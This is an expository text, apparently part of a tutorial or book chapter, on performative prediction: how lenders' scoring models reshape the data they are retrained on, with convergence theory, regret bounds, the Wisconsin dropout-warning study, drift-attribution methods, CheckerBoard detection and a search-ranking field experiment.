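A lender that takes the mean return m as given minimizes its loss by setting θ = m. Starting from θ = 0, it observes a mean return of 1 and sets θ to 1. The mean return rises to 1.25, so the lender sets θ to 1.25, and then to 1.3125 and 1.328. The values settle at 1.33, where θ = 1 + 0.25θ, and the lender's data stop changing.

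To find the optimum, the lender has to put the response into the loss before minimizing it:

PR(θ) = ½θ² − θ(1 + 0.25θ) = 0.25θ² − θ

This is lowest at θ = 2, where the profit is 1. At the stable point the profit is 0.89. Retraining therefore stops the visible drift without reaching the best model, and the lender cannot tell this from its data, because at 1.33 the return is exactly what it planned for. If the lender started at the optimum, retraining would move it away. At θ = 2 the mean return is 1.5, so the lender would cut the scheme to 1.5 and then further toward 1.33. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers.

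"Optimal" means only that the lender's own loss is as low as possible, which can be bad for borrowers. Perdomo and colleagues give a biased-coin example whose arithmetic also works for lending. Suppose half the applicants have a poor credit record and half have a good one. The model predicts a default probability of ½ + θ for the first group and ½ − θ for the second. The true probabilities are ½ + (0.2 + 0.25θ) and ½ − (0.2 + 0.25θ), because people with worse scores pay higher interest. (These default rates are unrealistically high, but they keep the numbers simple.) The stable model has θ = 0.267. It predicts that 77% of people with poor records will default, and 77% do. The optimal model has θ = 0.4. It predicts that 90% of them will default, but 80% do.

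The optimal model is less well calibrated but has a lower average squared error (0.170 compared with 0.179). Its exaggerated scores make applicants' behavior easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, which means fitting the data as they are. A lender that wanted both accurate scores and fewer defaults would have to include defaults in its loss function.

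### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough. The threshold depends on two properties of the loss. The first, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The second, μ, is the least curvature the loss has as θ varies, and a loss with μ above zero is strongly convex. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most

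εβ/μ

When ε is large, changing the model shifts the data a lot. When β is large, shifting the data changes the slope of the loss a lot, and when μ is large, that change in slope moves the minimum of the loss only a little. If the factor is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. In the loan scheme, β and μ both equal 1, so the factor is 0.25, and the successive distances from the stable point are 1.33, 0.33 and 0.083.

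The stable model is then also within a distance of 2Lε/μ of any optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. If the scheme's size can range from 0 to 2, L is 2 and the bound is 1. The actual distance is 0.67.

Retraining can fail once the factor reaches 1. With ε = 1.5, the lender's successive choices are 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125, and they keep growing. With ε = −1.5, meaning that a larger scheme attracts worse borrowers, they are 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.625, and the swings keep widening. The theorem's condition is the same for both cases because it depends only on the size of the response, but the cases need different treatment. With ε = −1.5, the response opposes the model's changes, so if the lender moves only a fifth of the way to each newly trained value, the swings die out and θ settles at 0.4. With ε = 1.5, the response reinforces the changes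 so strongly that the same partial updates only slow the growth.

#### The credit simulation

To try the theory on something closer to real lending, Perdomo and colleagues took the records of 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, 45% of whom had defaulted. Each record had ten features. The researchers let applicants alter three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real-estate loans they had. Applicants wanted a low predicted risk but paid a price for changing, and the best compromise was to move each alterable feature from x to

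x − εθ

where θ is the model's weight on that feature. If the model treats open credit lines as a warning sign, applicants close some. Closing them doesn't affect whether they later repay.

The bank retrained a logistic regression each time applicants responded to it. The model stopped changing after a few rounds when ε was small, but retraining diverged when ε was large. In a second version with only two features, both of which applicants could change, retraining led to a stable model near the optimum when ε was small, and the model oscillated when ε was large.

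Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition for full retraining. At that value, applicants change a feature with a weight of 0.5 by only 0.005 of a standard deviation. The researchers also tested a method that takes one small step per round. It converged at small ε too, although none of the tested values met the condition proved for it. A lender whose case doesn't meet the condition therefore can't conclude that retraining will fail.

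The simulated shift changes both P(x) and P(y | x). After applicants react to the model, someone with three open credit lines may be a person who used to have four and is as likely to default as before. Importance weighting would therefore not correct the bank's old data. It suits a reward model because people's preferences between two given answers stay the same.

### Adding changes from outside

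Lee and Zrnic put exogenous shifts back in with the mixture described earlier, D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t, in which P_t is the part of the data that the model does not affect. The stable model can now differ from one round to the next. Retraining in round t multiplies the distance to that round's stable model by at most

(1 − α_t)εβ/μ

so people who don't react to the model make retraining more likely to converge. Take the loan scheme with ε = 1.5, which diverged, and let half the returns come from borrowers whose mean return is 1 whatever the lender does. The overall mean is 0.5(1 + 1.5θ) + 0.5 × 1 = 1 + 0.75θ. The factor has fallen from 1.5 to 0.75, and the lender's choices are now 1, 1.75, 2.31 and 2.73, on the way to 4.

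Suppose the economy improves and the unaffected borrowers' mean return rises from 1 to 2. At first the overall mean rises by 0.5. The lender then expands the scheme by 0.5, which raises the mean by another 0.375, and so on, until the total increase is 2. If the lender had kept its old scheme, the mean would have risen by only 0.5. By the counterfactual test, with the old scheme as the alternative, three quarters of the final shift is therefore self-induced, although an outside event set it off. An analyst who traced the shift to the economic upturn and attributed all of it to that cause would overestimate the upturn's direct effect fourfold.

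#### Regret relative to the stable models

Since the target moves, Lee and Zrnic measure success by regret, which is the total over T rounds of the difference in performative risk between the lender's model and a reference model. For stability regret, the reference is each round's stable model. The bound for retraining is

stability regret ≤ G/(1 − c) × (initial distance + path length)

where G is the most that performative risk can change per unit of θ, and c is the largest contraction factor in any round. The path length is the total distance that the stable model travels over the T rounds.

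The bound adds up the gaps between the lender's model and the stable model. In the example with c = 0.75, a lender that starts at 0 is 4 units from the stable model, then 3, then 2.25, and these distances sum to 4/(1 − 0.75) = 16. Each later move of the stable model opens a new gap that closes in the same way, so the lender recovers from a single jump. If instead the unaffected borrowers' mean return rises by 0.1 every round, the stable model moves by 0.2 every round, and the lender ends up trailing it permanently by 0.8.

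Lee and Zrnic tested this on records of 30,000 credit-card customers, again with simulated reactions. The outside component was a group of people who did not react. When the group's average features changed at random every round, retraining did better if the group's share of the data shrank quickly. When the averages stayed fixed, retraining did better if the share shrank slowly, and regret was lowest when nobody reacted at all. An unresponsive group therefore makes the lender's task easier unless its features keep changing, which harms retraining.

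Low stability regret does not guarantee a good model, however, because the stable model may be poor. In the first loan example, a lender that stayed at 1.33 would have no stability regret but would earn 0.11 less per round than it could.

#### Regret relative to the optimal models

Optimality regret compares the lender's model with each round's optimal model, and ordinary retraining is not enough to keep it low. Lee and Zrnic analyze a method in which the lender splits the population in half, shifts the model's parameters in a random direction for one half and in the opposite direction for the other, and then moves them in the direction that gave the lower loss.

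In the first loan example, a lender at the stable point could try 1.43 on half of the applicants and 1.23 on the other half. The profits would be about 0.92 and 0.85, so the lender would learn that it should expand, which retraining would not reveal. Both halves share the same economy, so a downturn would affect both and the comparison would still isolate the effect of the model. The comparison assumes that each half reacts only to its own model, so applicants who swap advice across the halves would blur the difference.

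If the performative risk is convex in every round, meaning that its graph never curves downward, the method's regret is at most of the order of

d√T × (1 + path length)

where d is the number of parameters and the path is now that of the optimal models. Without outside change, the average regret per round shrinks like d/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. With outside change, the guarantee that the average will vanish requires a path length that grows more slowly than √T. For stability regret it is enough that the path grows more slowly than T. Neither bound promises a vanishing average if the target moves by a fixed amount every round.

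The convexity condition is also stricter than the condition for retraining to converge. In the loan scheme, convexity requires (1 − α)ε to be below ½, whereas retraining converges whenever this product is below 1. The example with ε = 1.5 and α = 0.5 has a product of 0.75, so it meets only the retraining condition. Retraining settles at θ = 4, but the profit is 0.25θ² + θ, which keeps rising with θ, so the best θ is the largest the lender can set. The lender's model could therefore converge very far from the optimum.

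### Where the assumptions fail

#### Memory

The map D(θ) depends only on the deployed model, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same data both times. The credit simulation in the WhyNot software package resets applicants to their original records before each response. An optional setting makes them start from their latest records instead.

Whether applicants' responses accumulate from round to round can determine whether retraining converges. In the first loan example, suppose each round's response adds 0.25θ to the previous mean return instead of to the original 1. The lender's choices then grow by a quarter each round (1, 1.25, 1.56, 1.95) instead of settling at 1.33. Real applicants probably lie between these extremes. A closed credit card, for example, stays closed from one application to the next, so its effect persists, but the applicant can't close it again to add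 to that effect.

#### Abrupt responses

The sensitivity condition rules out sudden jumps, but lenders often use cutoffs, which can cause them. Suppose a bank offers debt counseling to a group of borrowers if it predicts a default probability of at least ½, and suppose borrowers never default with counseling and always default without it. If the model predicts 1, nobody defaults. The retrained model then predicts 0, the bank withdraws the counseling, and everybody defaults. With further retraining, the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, always with the largest possible error. The optimal prediction, ½, has a quarter of the squared error. Perdomo and colleagues use a map of this form to show that a stable model need not exist.

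Abrupt responses may also explain an apparent conflict between two results. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that in the standard economic model, in which all applicants calculate their best response exactly, stable points disappear as soon as some applicants don't react. Lee and Zrnic find that such applicants help retraining converge. But they assume a smooth response, and exact calculation produces jumps, because an applicant makes an effort only if it is enough to cross the cutoff. Adding noise to applicants' responses makes the conclusions about stability more robust, and noise is realistic because few applicants know the lender's formula.

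#### Loss functions without enough curvature

Suppose the loss is yθ, θ can range from −1 to 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. If θ starts positive, y is also positive, and θ = −1 minimizes the loss. Deploying θ = −1 makes y negative, so θ = 1 now minimizes the loss. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 for any positive ε, however small. This loss is convex but has no curvature, so μ is zero.

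Neural networks usually fail the convexity condition too, because their loss has many local minima in the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence under a different condition, on how the data change with the model's predictions rather than with its parameters. This condition suits lending because applicants react to the scores they receive and never see the network's weights.

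#### A fixed mixture

Lee and Zrnic let the share α_t vary but hold the responsive part D(θ) fixed. In a recession, applicants may have more reason to improve their scores and less money to do it with, so the response itself would change. The mixture can represent a stronger response only as a smaller unaffected share. Lee and Zrnic point out that the two kinds of regret still make sense if the whole map varies over time, but their proofs don't cover that case.

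### How strong the effects are

Both credit experiments used real records and invented reactions, so they can't show how much real applicants react. That probably depends on the lender's size. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple market model in which a monopolist has the most power to change people's behavior, while two firms with interchangeable services have none. Few applicants would rearrange their finances for one small bank when they could go to another.

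For a dominant firm the effect may be large. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner sketch a calculation for Google Search and a competing price-comparison site. In online experiments, consistently moving the top result down diverted as much as 66% of its clicks. If 80% of the site's search referrals come from Google, 70% of these occur while the site is in the top two results, and the average effect is 80% of the maximum, Google can influence about 30% of the traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). The shares are assumed, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement.

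#### Wisconsin's early-warning system

The best long-term evidence comes from schools. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time and labeled students as low, moderate or high risk. A high-risk label was meant to lead the school to help the student graduate, which would make the prediction wrong. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) covers about 215,000 students scored in eighth grade. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group.

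These figures can't show whether the labels changed anything, so the researchers compared students whose adjusted scores were within 0.01 of the cutoff between labels, in districts that used the system. Students just below the cutoff of 0.785 got the high-risk label and those just above it got the moderate label, but the two groups were otherwise much alike. Comparing them therefore approximates randomly assigning the labels.

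The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval: −2 to 11.6). The moderate label, compared with the low one, raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (interval: −2.7 to 7.1). Both results are compatible with no effect. When the researchers doubled the window around the cutoff, the estimate for the high-risk label fell to 2.4 points.

They also tested whether knowing a student's prediction, in addition to the student's other data, helped to forecast graduation, as it should if the predictions influence students. It made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against an influence, because the system calculated its predictions from the same data. Two students with identical data could get different predictions only if they were in different years and the state had retrained the model in between.

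Even if the 4.8-point estimate is right, the effect would be almost invisible in a monitoring chart. About 11% of students got the high-risk label, so an effect of that size on all of them would raise the statewide graduation rate by about half a point, from a level near 90%. A slightly better economy or a change in graduation rules could easily hide it.

The scores were too pessimistic, which is the error that successful warnings would cause. White students with scores of about 0.35 graduated roughly 80% of the time, as did non-White students with scores of about 0.6. (A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have reached these White students before the non-White students, who were at equal risk.) But these errors of 45 and 20 points are far larger than the estimated effect of a label. Unless the system helped students away from the cutoff much more than those near it,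 most of the pessimism must have another cause. A lender that found its own model too pessimistic could likewise compare the error with the estimated effect of its interventions before crediting them.

One reason for a small effect may be that little happened after a warning. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record how schools responded. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also found that a model using only facts about schools and districts would have picked out a group with a 68% graduation rate, compared with 61% for a model that also used facts about individuals. They argue that Wisconsin's main problem is a lack of effective help, and that finding the students who need it is comparatively easy.

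### When to retrain and when to anticipate

Retraining on recent data suits an outside change that happens once or slowly. If outside conditions instead vary at random from month to month, the lender would do better to use an average over a longer period, because the latest month is little help in predicting the next.

Retraining can also cope with a self-induced shift if the response is weak, smooth and quick. A lender can roughly gauge whether the response is weak by comparing successive models. In the first loan example, θ changed by 1, then 0.25, then 0.0625, and the constant ratio of a quarter is the contraction factor. A ratio near or above 1 is a warning that the response may be too strong, though an outside shift during the same rounds would distort the ratio. Deploying two slightly different models at once gives a cleaner estimate, and the next case develops this into a test for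 self-induced drift.

A model's effect on the people it scores can take years to reach its training data. Wisconsin retrained its model every year on the five most recent groups of students whose outcomes it knew. For the 2020–21 school year, the newest of these groups had been in eighth grade in 2015–16. With that five-year lag, the first eighth-graders to receive scores, those of 2013–14, could not have entered the training data before 2018–19. A lender that offers five-year loans has a similar delay. It may retrain several times before it sees the full effect of its first model, and each new model will seem to fit the data well.

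When applicants respond strongly or slowly, or when the stable model leads to large losses, the lender has to anticipate the response. It can run split deployments like those of Lee and Zrnic, which take many rounds but need no theory of how people react. Or it can model applicants' behavior and choose the θ that does best under that model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that even a somewhat wrong model of the response can do better than the first approach when data are scarce, although its error doesn't go away with more data.

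A lender can also make its model harder to game. In the credit experiment in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, the stable model relied less on features that applicants could manipulate and more on those they could not. This makes sense when applicants only change their paperwork, but it could be a mistake in an economic downturn, because the features applicants can alter, such as how much of their credit they are using, may be the first to show that they are in trouble.

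## A test that provokes the shift in order to detect it

Suppose a lender has used the same scoring model for three years and defaults are rising. The economy may have got worse, or the model may be the cause, because high interest rates based on its scores in the first year may be pushing borrowers into default in the third. The lender's records could look the same either way.

More records of the same kind would not help. Let P_t be the data the lender observed in month t under its model θ, and let D_t(θ′) be the data another model θ′ would have produced that month. One possibility is that D_t(θ′) = P_t in every month, which makes the whole change exogenous. Another is that D_t(θ′) = P₁ in every month, so nothing would have changed under θ′ and the whole change is self-induced. Both possibilities fit the record because they differ only in the data they assign to θ′, which nobody ran. Statisticians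 say that the model's effect is not identifiable from these data.

To get further, the lender needs either assumptions about how the data arise or some variation in the predictions that does not come from the applicants.

### Locating a change without intervening

Passive methods use only the records a system produces in normal operation. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2023) presents one that divides a rise in a model's average error among the mechanisms that generate the data. A mechanism here is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes, such as vital signs given a patient's age. The analyst has to supply a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly cause which.

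The analyst can use the graph to work out what the data would look like if only some mechanisms had changed, and can estimate the model's error on such data by importance weighting. The Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint gain, then assigns to each mechanism the error it adds, averaged over all the orders in which the mechanisms could have changed.

For example, suppose a model predicts y = x. In the old data, x has mean 1 and variance 1, and y is x plus noise. In the new data, the mean of x is 2, and y is 1.5x plus the same noise. The average squared error has risen by 1.25. The change in x adds nothing if it comes first, because y is still x plus noise, and 0.75 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.375. The change in slope adds 0.5 if it comes first and 1.25 if it comes second, so its share is 0.875. With two mechanisms, the Shapley value splits the interaction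 equally, as averaging did for the bank's default rate.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on patients from the US Midwest, after removing some older ones to create a known shift, and tested it on 250 patients from the South. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was worse by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the difference in age. When the researchers added older Midwestern patients to the training data, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%.

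The result depends on the causal graph. The same rise in error can come from a change in x that alters y or from a change in y that alters x, and we generally cannot tell which from the data alone. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) use hypothesis tests that don't require a full graph. They first test whether any sizable subgroup has had a large loss of accuracy, and then whether a change in a few variables could explain it. A variable stays on the list of explanations if the test fails to reject it, so with little data the list may include variables unrelated to the loss.

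Neither method shows whether the model caused the shift. For example, both could trace a loss of accuracy to patients' age without showing whether the town was ageing or a triage model had driven younger people elsewhere. Adding the model to the causal graph would not solve this. A mechanism that has not changed always gets a Shapley value of zero, so a model that has run untouched for three years would get zero even if its delayed effects had caused every other change in the graph.

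### Changes in the data pipeline

Data can shift even when neither the model nor the world has changed. Companies compute a model's inputs in a pipeline of tables and programs, and a fault there can look like a change in people's behavior. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) give the example of a music-streaming service that uses a model to predict which subscribers will leave. If users really listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them leave. If the pipeline fails to match some users to their listening records and fills in zeros, recorded activity falls in the same way, but no one is more likely to leave.

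Such a fault is usually exogenous by the counterfactual test, because it would have happened whatever the model predicted. But retraining, the usual remedy for an exogenous shift, would be a mistake. The model would learn from the faulty data that many loyal subscribers have zero activity, and it would be wrong again as soon as engineers repaired the pipeline.

The researchers measured how much a wrong guess about the source matters. They estimated the model's current F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, without using any current outcomes. Importance weighting treats the shift as a change in users. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and carries over the old outcomes, which treats the shift as a change in how the pipeline records the same users. The table gives the average error of each estimate:

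| What really changed | Assume no effect on F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Pipeline zeroed half the activity records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was right. When the assumption was wrong or only partly right, the engineers would have done better to assume that the F1 score had not changed.

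Leest and colleagues use the pipeline's logs, which can record whether each matching step succeeded. They reproduce the logged faults in old data with known outcomes, then reweight those data using columns that the faults did not affect. When they simulated missing-data faults in the streaming data, the average error of their F1 estimate was 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting and 0.157 for optimal transport. They assumed in these tests that engineers had already found every fault.

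In a 12-week illustration, the method missed a sharp fall in the model's performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The cause of that jump is unknown. Even if the method had caught the fall, it would have attributed whatever the pipeline faults did not explain to a change in the population. Suppose the company offers discounts to subscribers whom the model expects to leave, and many of them stay. The method would classify this as a population change, even though the model caused it. Checking the pipeline is still a good first step, because it takes little effort and can rule out a false alarm before anyone experiments on users.

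### CheckerBoard detection

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues proposed a more direct method, CheckerBoard detection, in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*. It temporarily replaces a model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. If later data change in step with the pattern, the predictions are influencing the data.

#### The three stages

In the first stage, the analyst divides the range of one input into blocks. Suppose the input runs from −1 to 1 and is split into two blocks at zero. For the first 1,000 items, the system predicts class 0 for everything in the lower block and class 1 for everything in the upper one. It swaps these predictions after every 1,000 items. The number of items between swaps is the trial length, τ.

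Suppose class 1 means an applicant who will repay, the lender approves everyone it predicts to be in class 1, and approved applicants encourage similar people to apply. Reliable applicants in the upper block should then become more common while the lender approves that block, and stop becoming more common after the swap. This is a self-fulfilling loop. In a self-defeating loop, cases become rarer after a given prediction, as when fraudsters abandon a method the bank has learned to catch.

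In the second stage, the analyst measures these changes by comparing the first 100 items of each trial with the last 100. For each class, the analyst calculates how much the density changed where the predictions were right and how much it changed where they were wrong. With 100,000 items and a trial length of 1,000, this gives 100 changes of each kind per class.

In the third stage, the analyst applies a Mann–Whitney test to the two sets of changes. The test pairs every change in one set with every change in the other, giving 10,000 pairs, and counts the pairs in which the change that followed right predictions is larger. If predictions have no influence, the count should be near 5,000. A two-sided test at the 1% level detects an influence if the count is below about 3,950 or above about 6,050.

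The swaps separate the two kinds of shift. If the economy brings in more reliable applicants, their numbers rise whether the lender approves or refuses them, so the rise affects both sets of changes and largely cancels out.

#### Detection by strength of the loop

The researchers had no real data in which anyone had established a self-induced shift, so they simulated some. Each simulated item came from one of many clusters, and a cluster's weight determined how often it produced items. Whenever the system predicted an item correctly, the program raised the weight of its cluster by σ in a self-fulfilling loop, or lowered it by σ in a self-defeating one. The researchers ran each setting 50 times. For two of their experiments, these are the shares of runs with a detection:

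| Strength σ | Self-defeating loop | Self-fulfilling loop in one class only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no loop) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The 20 clusters in these runs had a total starting weight of about 10, and about 500 of the 1,000 predictions in a trial were correct. In the self-defeating loop, a σ of 0.001 therefore removed about 5% of the total weight during the first trial, and the method detected this half the time. A σ of 0.0001 removed about 0.5%, and detections were no more common than without a loop. Longer trials improved detection because the loop had more time to build up before each swap.

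Block width matters if an approved applicant attracts only roughly similar people. With narrow blocks, many newcomers fall into a neighboring block and get the opposite prediction, which weakens the loop. The researchers therefore recommend making the blocks as wide as possible.

#### Drift from outside

To simulate a sudden exogenous shift, the researchers moved every cluster to a random new position. This caused few false detections when there was no loop. When there was a loop, the detection rate fell only moderately until the moves became more frequent than the swaps. When the clusters moved gradually, the detection rate hardly changed.

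Gradual drift can still mislead the test if a cluster crosses from one block to another during a trial. A change that coincides with the swaps would be worse. If a lender swapped every 12 hours and different people applied by day and by night, each block would always get one prediction by day and the other by night, and the difference between day and night applicants would look like an effect of the predictions. The lender could avoid this by choosing each trial's pattern at random instead of alternating.

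#### Comparison with ordinary detectors

The researchers also tested two widely used drift detectors. ADWIN monitors the data themselves for changes, whereas DDM raises an alarm when a model's error rate rises. Both need a model to run, so the researchers paired each with a simple rule that predicted class 1 whenever the input was above zero.

ADWIN detected the loop at every strength except the lowest, and did better than CheckerBoard. DDM never detected it. In these simulations the loop made correctly predicted cases more common, so the error rate fell as the data shifted. An engineer who monitored only errors would have concluded that the model was improving. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) notes that drift detectors in general never observe drift directly and have to infer it from a learner's statistics.

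ADWIN had a better detection rate, but it can't replace CheckerBoard because it would also have raised an alarm if the economy had changed. A lender could run ADWIN all the time without harming applicants and start a CheckerBoard test only after an alarm, but by then it might be too late for the test to work.

#### Why a negative result proves little

CheckerBoard detects changes, so it can miss a loop that has already settled and no longer produces any. In tests, the above-zero rule handled some of the items and the checkerboard handled the rest. The detection rate was 100% when the checkerboard handled every item, 58% when the rule handled a quarter of them, and 4% when it handled half. Detection fell because the rule had quickly brought the data to a performatively stable state, with mostly class 1 above zero and mostly class 0 below. When random predictions, which cause no shift of their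 own, replaced the rule's, they could make up as much as 75% of the total before detection suffered much.

A lender whose model has run for three years could therefore get a negative result even if the model has completely changed who applies. The researchers suggest starting with the checkerboard alone and gradually switching to the model, which would suit a new product better than an old one.

The test also failed at every loop strength on a set of credit-card transactions of which only 0.172% were fraudulent. On loan and water-quality data, it worked almost perfectly for all but the weakest loop. The researchers had added simulated loops to all three datasets. A window of 100 transactions contains 0.17 frauds on average, so about five windows in six contain none and there is no density to compare. An average of ten frauds per window would require windows of nearly 6,000 transactions and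 much longer trials.

#### Why a positive result needs care

Without a loop, the test should produce a false detection in about 1% of runs for each class. The actual rate ranged from 0% to 20% across experiments. Testing two classes could explain a rise to about 2%, but not to 10% or 20%. One possible reason is that a Mann–Whitney test assumes independent values, but here each trial contributes a value to both sets from the same two windows. A lender that chose its patterns at random could find its own false-detection rate by repeatedly shuffling the record of which pattern it used in which trial and redoing the calculation.

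*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that a drift detection shows at best that two chosen windows of data differ, and that different windows can give different results. CheckerBoard is less exposed to this problem than ordinary detectors because the swaps fix where each trial starts and ends. But the analyst still chooses the trial length, and the right length depends on how fast people respond, which is unknown before the test.

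#### The cost of wrong predictions

The test's biggest drawback is its effect on the people who receive the predictions. Each block gets each label half the time, so about half of all predictions are wrong, however easy the cases are. In a test with 100,000 loan applicants, the lender would approve about half of those who would default and refuse about half of those who would repay. The researchers acknowledge that another method is needed where deliberate errors are infeasible or unethical. CheckerBoard could suit a system that orders search results or chooses advertisements, where a wrong prediction does little harm.

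Two of the researchers have since worked with a colleague on handling such a shift once it is known to occur. In *Performative Drift Resistant Classification using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025), Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl try to make a classifier resistant to the shift, for settings where retraining isn't always feasible. Their network learns a representation of the incoming data that does not change when the data shift.

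### Recording predictions as data

An analyst can sometimes measure a model's influence without any deliberate errors, if the company has kept a record of every prediction. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, train a second model that predicts the outcome y from a person's features x and the prediction ŷ that the person received. The aim is to learn

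M(x, ŷ) = the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ

With this function, the lender could run the counterfactual test on paper. It would take this year's applicants, replace their scores with the ones another model would have given them, and calculate how many would have defaulted.

The effect of a prediction is hard to separate from the effect of the features because most models give the same prediction to everyone with the same features. Suppose the true relation is y = x + 0.5ŷ and the deployed model predicts ŷ = 2x. Every record then satisfies both y = 2x and y = ŷ, so a second model could fit the data perfectly using only x or only ŷ. If the lender deployed a model that predicted 0 for everyone, the true outcome would be x, but the version using only x would forecast 2x and the version using only ŷ would forecast 0. Mendler-Dünner and her coauthors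 prove that M is not identifiable in such cases without further assumptions about the relation.

The Wisconsin researchers faced the same difficulty when they added each student's prediction to the data they used to forecast graduation.

#### Three conditions that make the effect identifiable

The safest solution is to vary the predictions randomly. If people with the same features receive different predictions by chance, differences in their outcomes show the effect of the predictions. The conclusions extend only to new models whose predictions lie within the range that people with those features could have received. Some systems already add suitable noise, for example to protect privacy. A lender, though, would have to charge similar applicants different interest rates by chance, which the paper describes as unrealistic under current regulation.

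The effect can also be identifiable if the deployed model is more complicated than the direct relation between features and outcomes. Suppose the model in the example predicts ŷ = 2x + x². The outcomes then follow y = 2x + 0.5x². If the direct effect of x is a straight line, the curved part can only come from the predictions, and its size gives the coefficient of 0.5. But if the direct effect is itself curved, the calculation gives the wrong answer, and the error can't be detected from the data.

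A third way is available when predictions take only a few values, such as "approve" and "refuse". The analyst can compare people just above and just below a cutoff, as the Wisconsin researchers did. Near the cutoff, the analyst needs to assume only that everything else varies smoothly. To extend the estimate to people far from the cutoff, the analyst has to assume that a prediction's effect doesn't depend on a person's features.

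#### When recorded predictions make forecasts worse

The researchers tested this on census records with simulated effects of predictions on income. They trained the second model on data from one deployed model and tested it on data from a very different one. When the deployed model was linear and contained no noise, the second model attributed the whole outcome to the deployed model's predictions and made larger errors than if it had ignored them. When any of the three conditions held, including the predictions removed nearly all of the additional error, and a small amount of noise was enough.

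Ignoring the predictions also causes errors. If each additional point of predicted risk raises actual risk by 0.5 points, and a new model's predictions differ from the old one's by 10 points, forecasts based on the old data will be wrong by 5 points.

The method assumes that predictions change people's outcomes but not which people appear, whereas CheckerBoard looks for changes in which cases arrive. A lender whose high interest rates cause defaults could use recorded predictions to measure the effect. The assumption fails if the lender's scores lead applicants to alter their features. It also fails if one person's prediction affects other people, for example if a refused applicant borrows from a relative who then defaults. Predictions cost almost nothing to store, and a company that has not kept them may be unable to reconstruct them later.

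### A field experiment on search rankings

Researchers can vary the output of a real search engine without doing much harm. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much the order of search results influences what people click. If a search engine learns from clicks, its rankings therefore influence its future training data.

The researchers had no access to Google's or Bing's ranking algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the page before the user saw it. For each search, the extension randomly showed either the original page or one of six alternatives. Three alternatives swapped two of the top three results. The other three hid advertisements or shopping boxes, and one of these also swapped the top two results. On Bing, the extension only swapped the top two results. A user who repeated a search saw the same arrangement, and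 the change took about 40 milliseconds.

Eighty-five people used the extension between September 2023 and January 2024. The researchers discarded each person's first four days of data, in case people behaved differently when they had just joined a study. After this and other cleaning, 45,625 of the 56,971 recorded clicks remained, nearly 99% of them on Google.

The top Google result received 43% of clicks in its normal position and 24% when it was swapped with the second, a loss of 44%. When it was swapped with the third, its share fell by 27 points, or more than half. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it moved down one position. Users were randomly assigned to the arrangements, so the news, the season and changes in users' interests can't explain these differences.

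Both a lower position and competing elements on the page contributed to the 66% loss used in the earlier calculation for Google Search. That figure compares pages where the first result was at the top, with no advertisements or boxes above it, to pages where it was second and the advertisements and boxes were present. It applies to searches that normally show a shopping box, which made up only 3.2% of the data.

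An earlier estimate, for advertisements, was smaller. *Performative Power* (2022) draws on an observational study in which an advertisement got about 21% more clicks in the first slot than in the second. In the experiment, the top search result got 79% more clicks in first place than in second (43% compared with 24%). One figure is for advertisements and the other is for search results, so the gap does not show that either is wrong.

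Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. A search engine that ranked results by clicks would therefore tend to keep almost any order it started with. But Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when placed there, so Google's ranking also reflects what people find relevant. Ordinary click records mix the effects of position and relevance. The experiment could separate them because it changed the order while keeping the results the same.

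#### Short and long effects

The participants were volunteers whom the researchers had contacted personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users. The European Commission had found a similar effect for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom, which suggests the result is not limited to this group. The Bing figures come from only about 600 searches, so they are much less certain.

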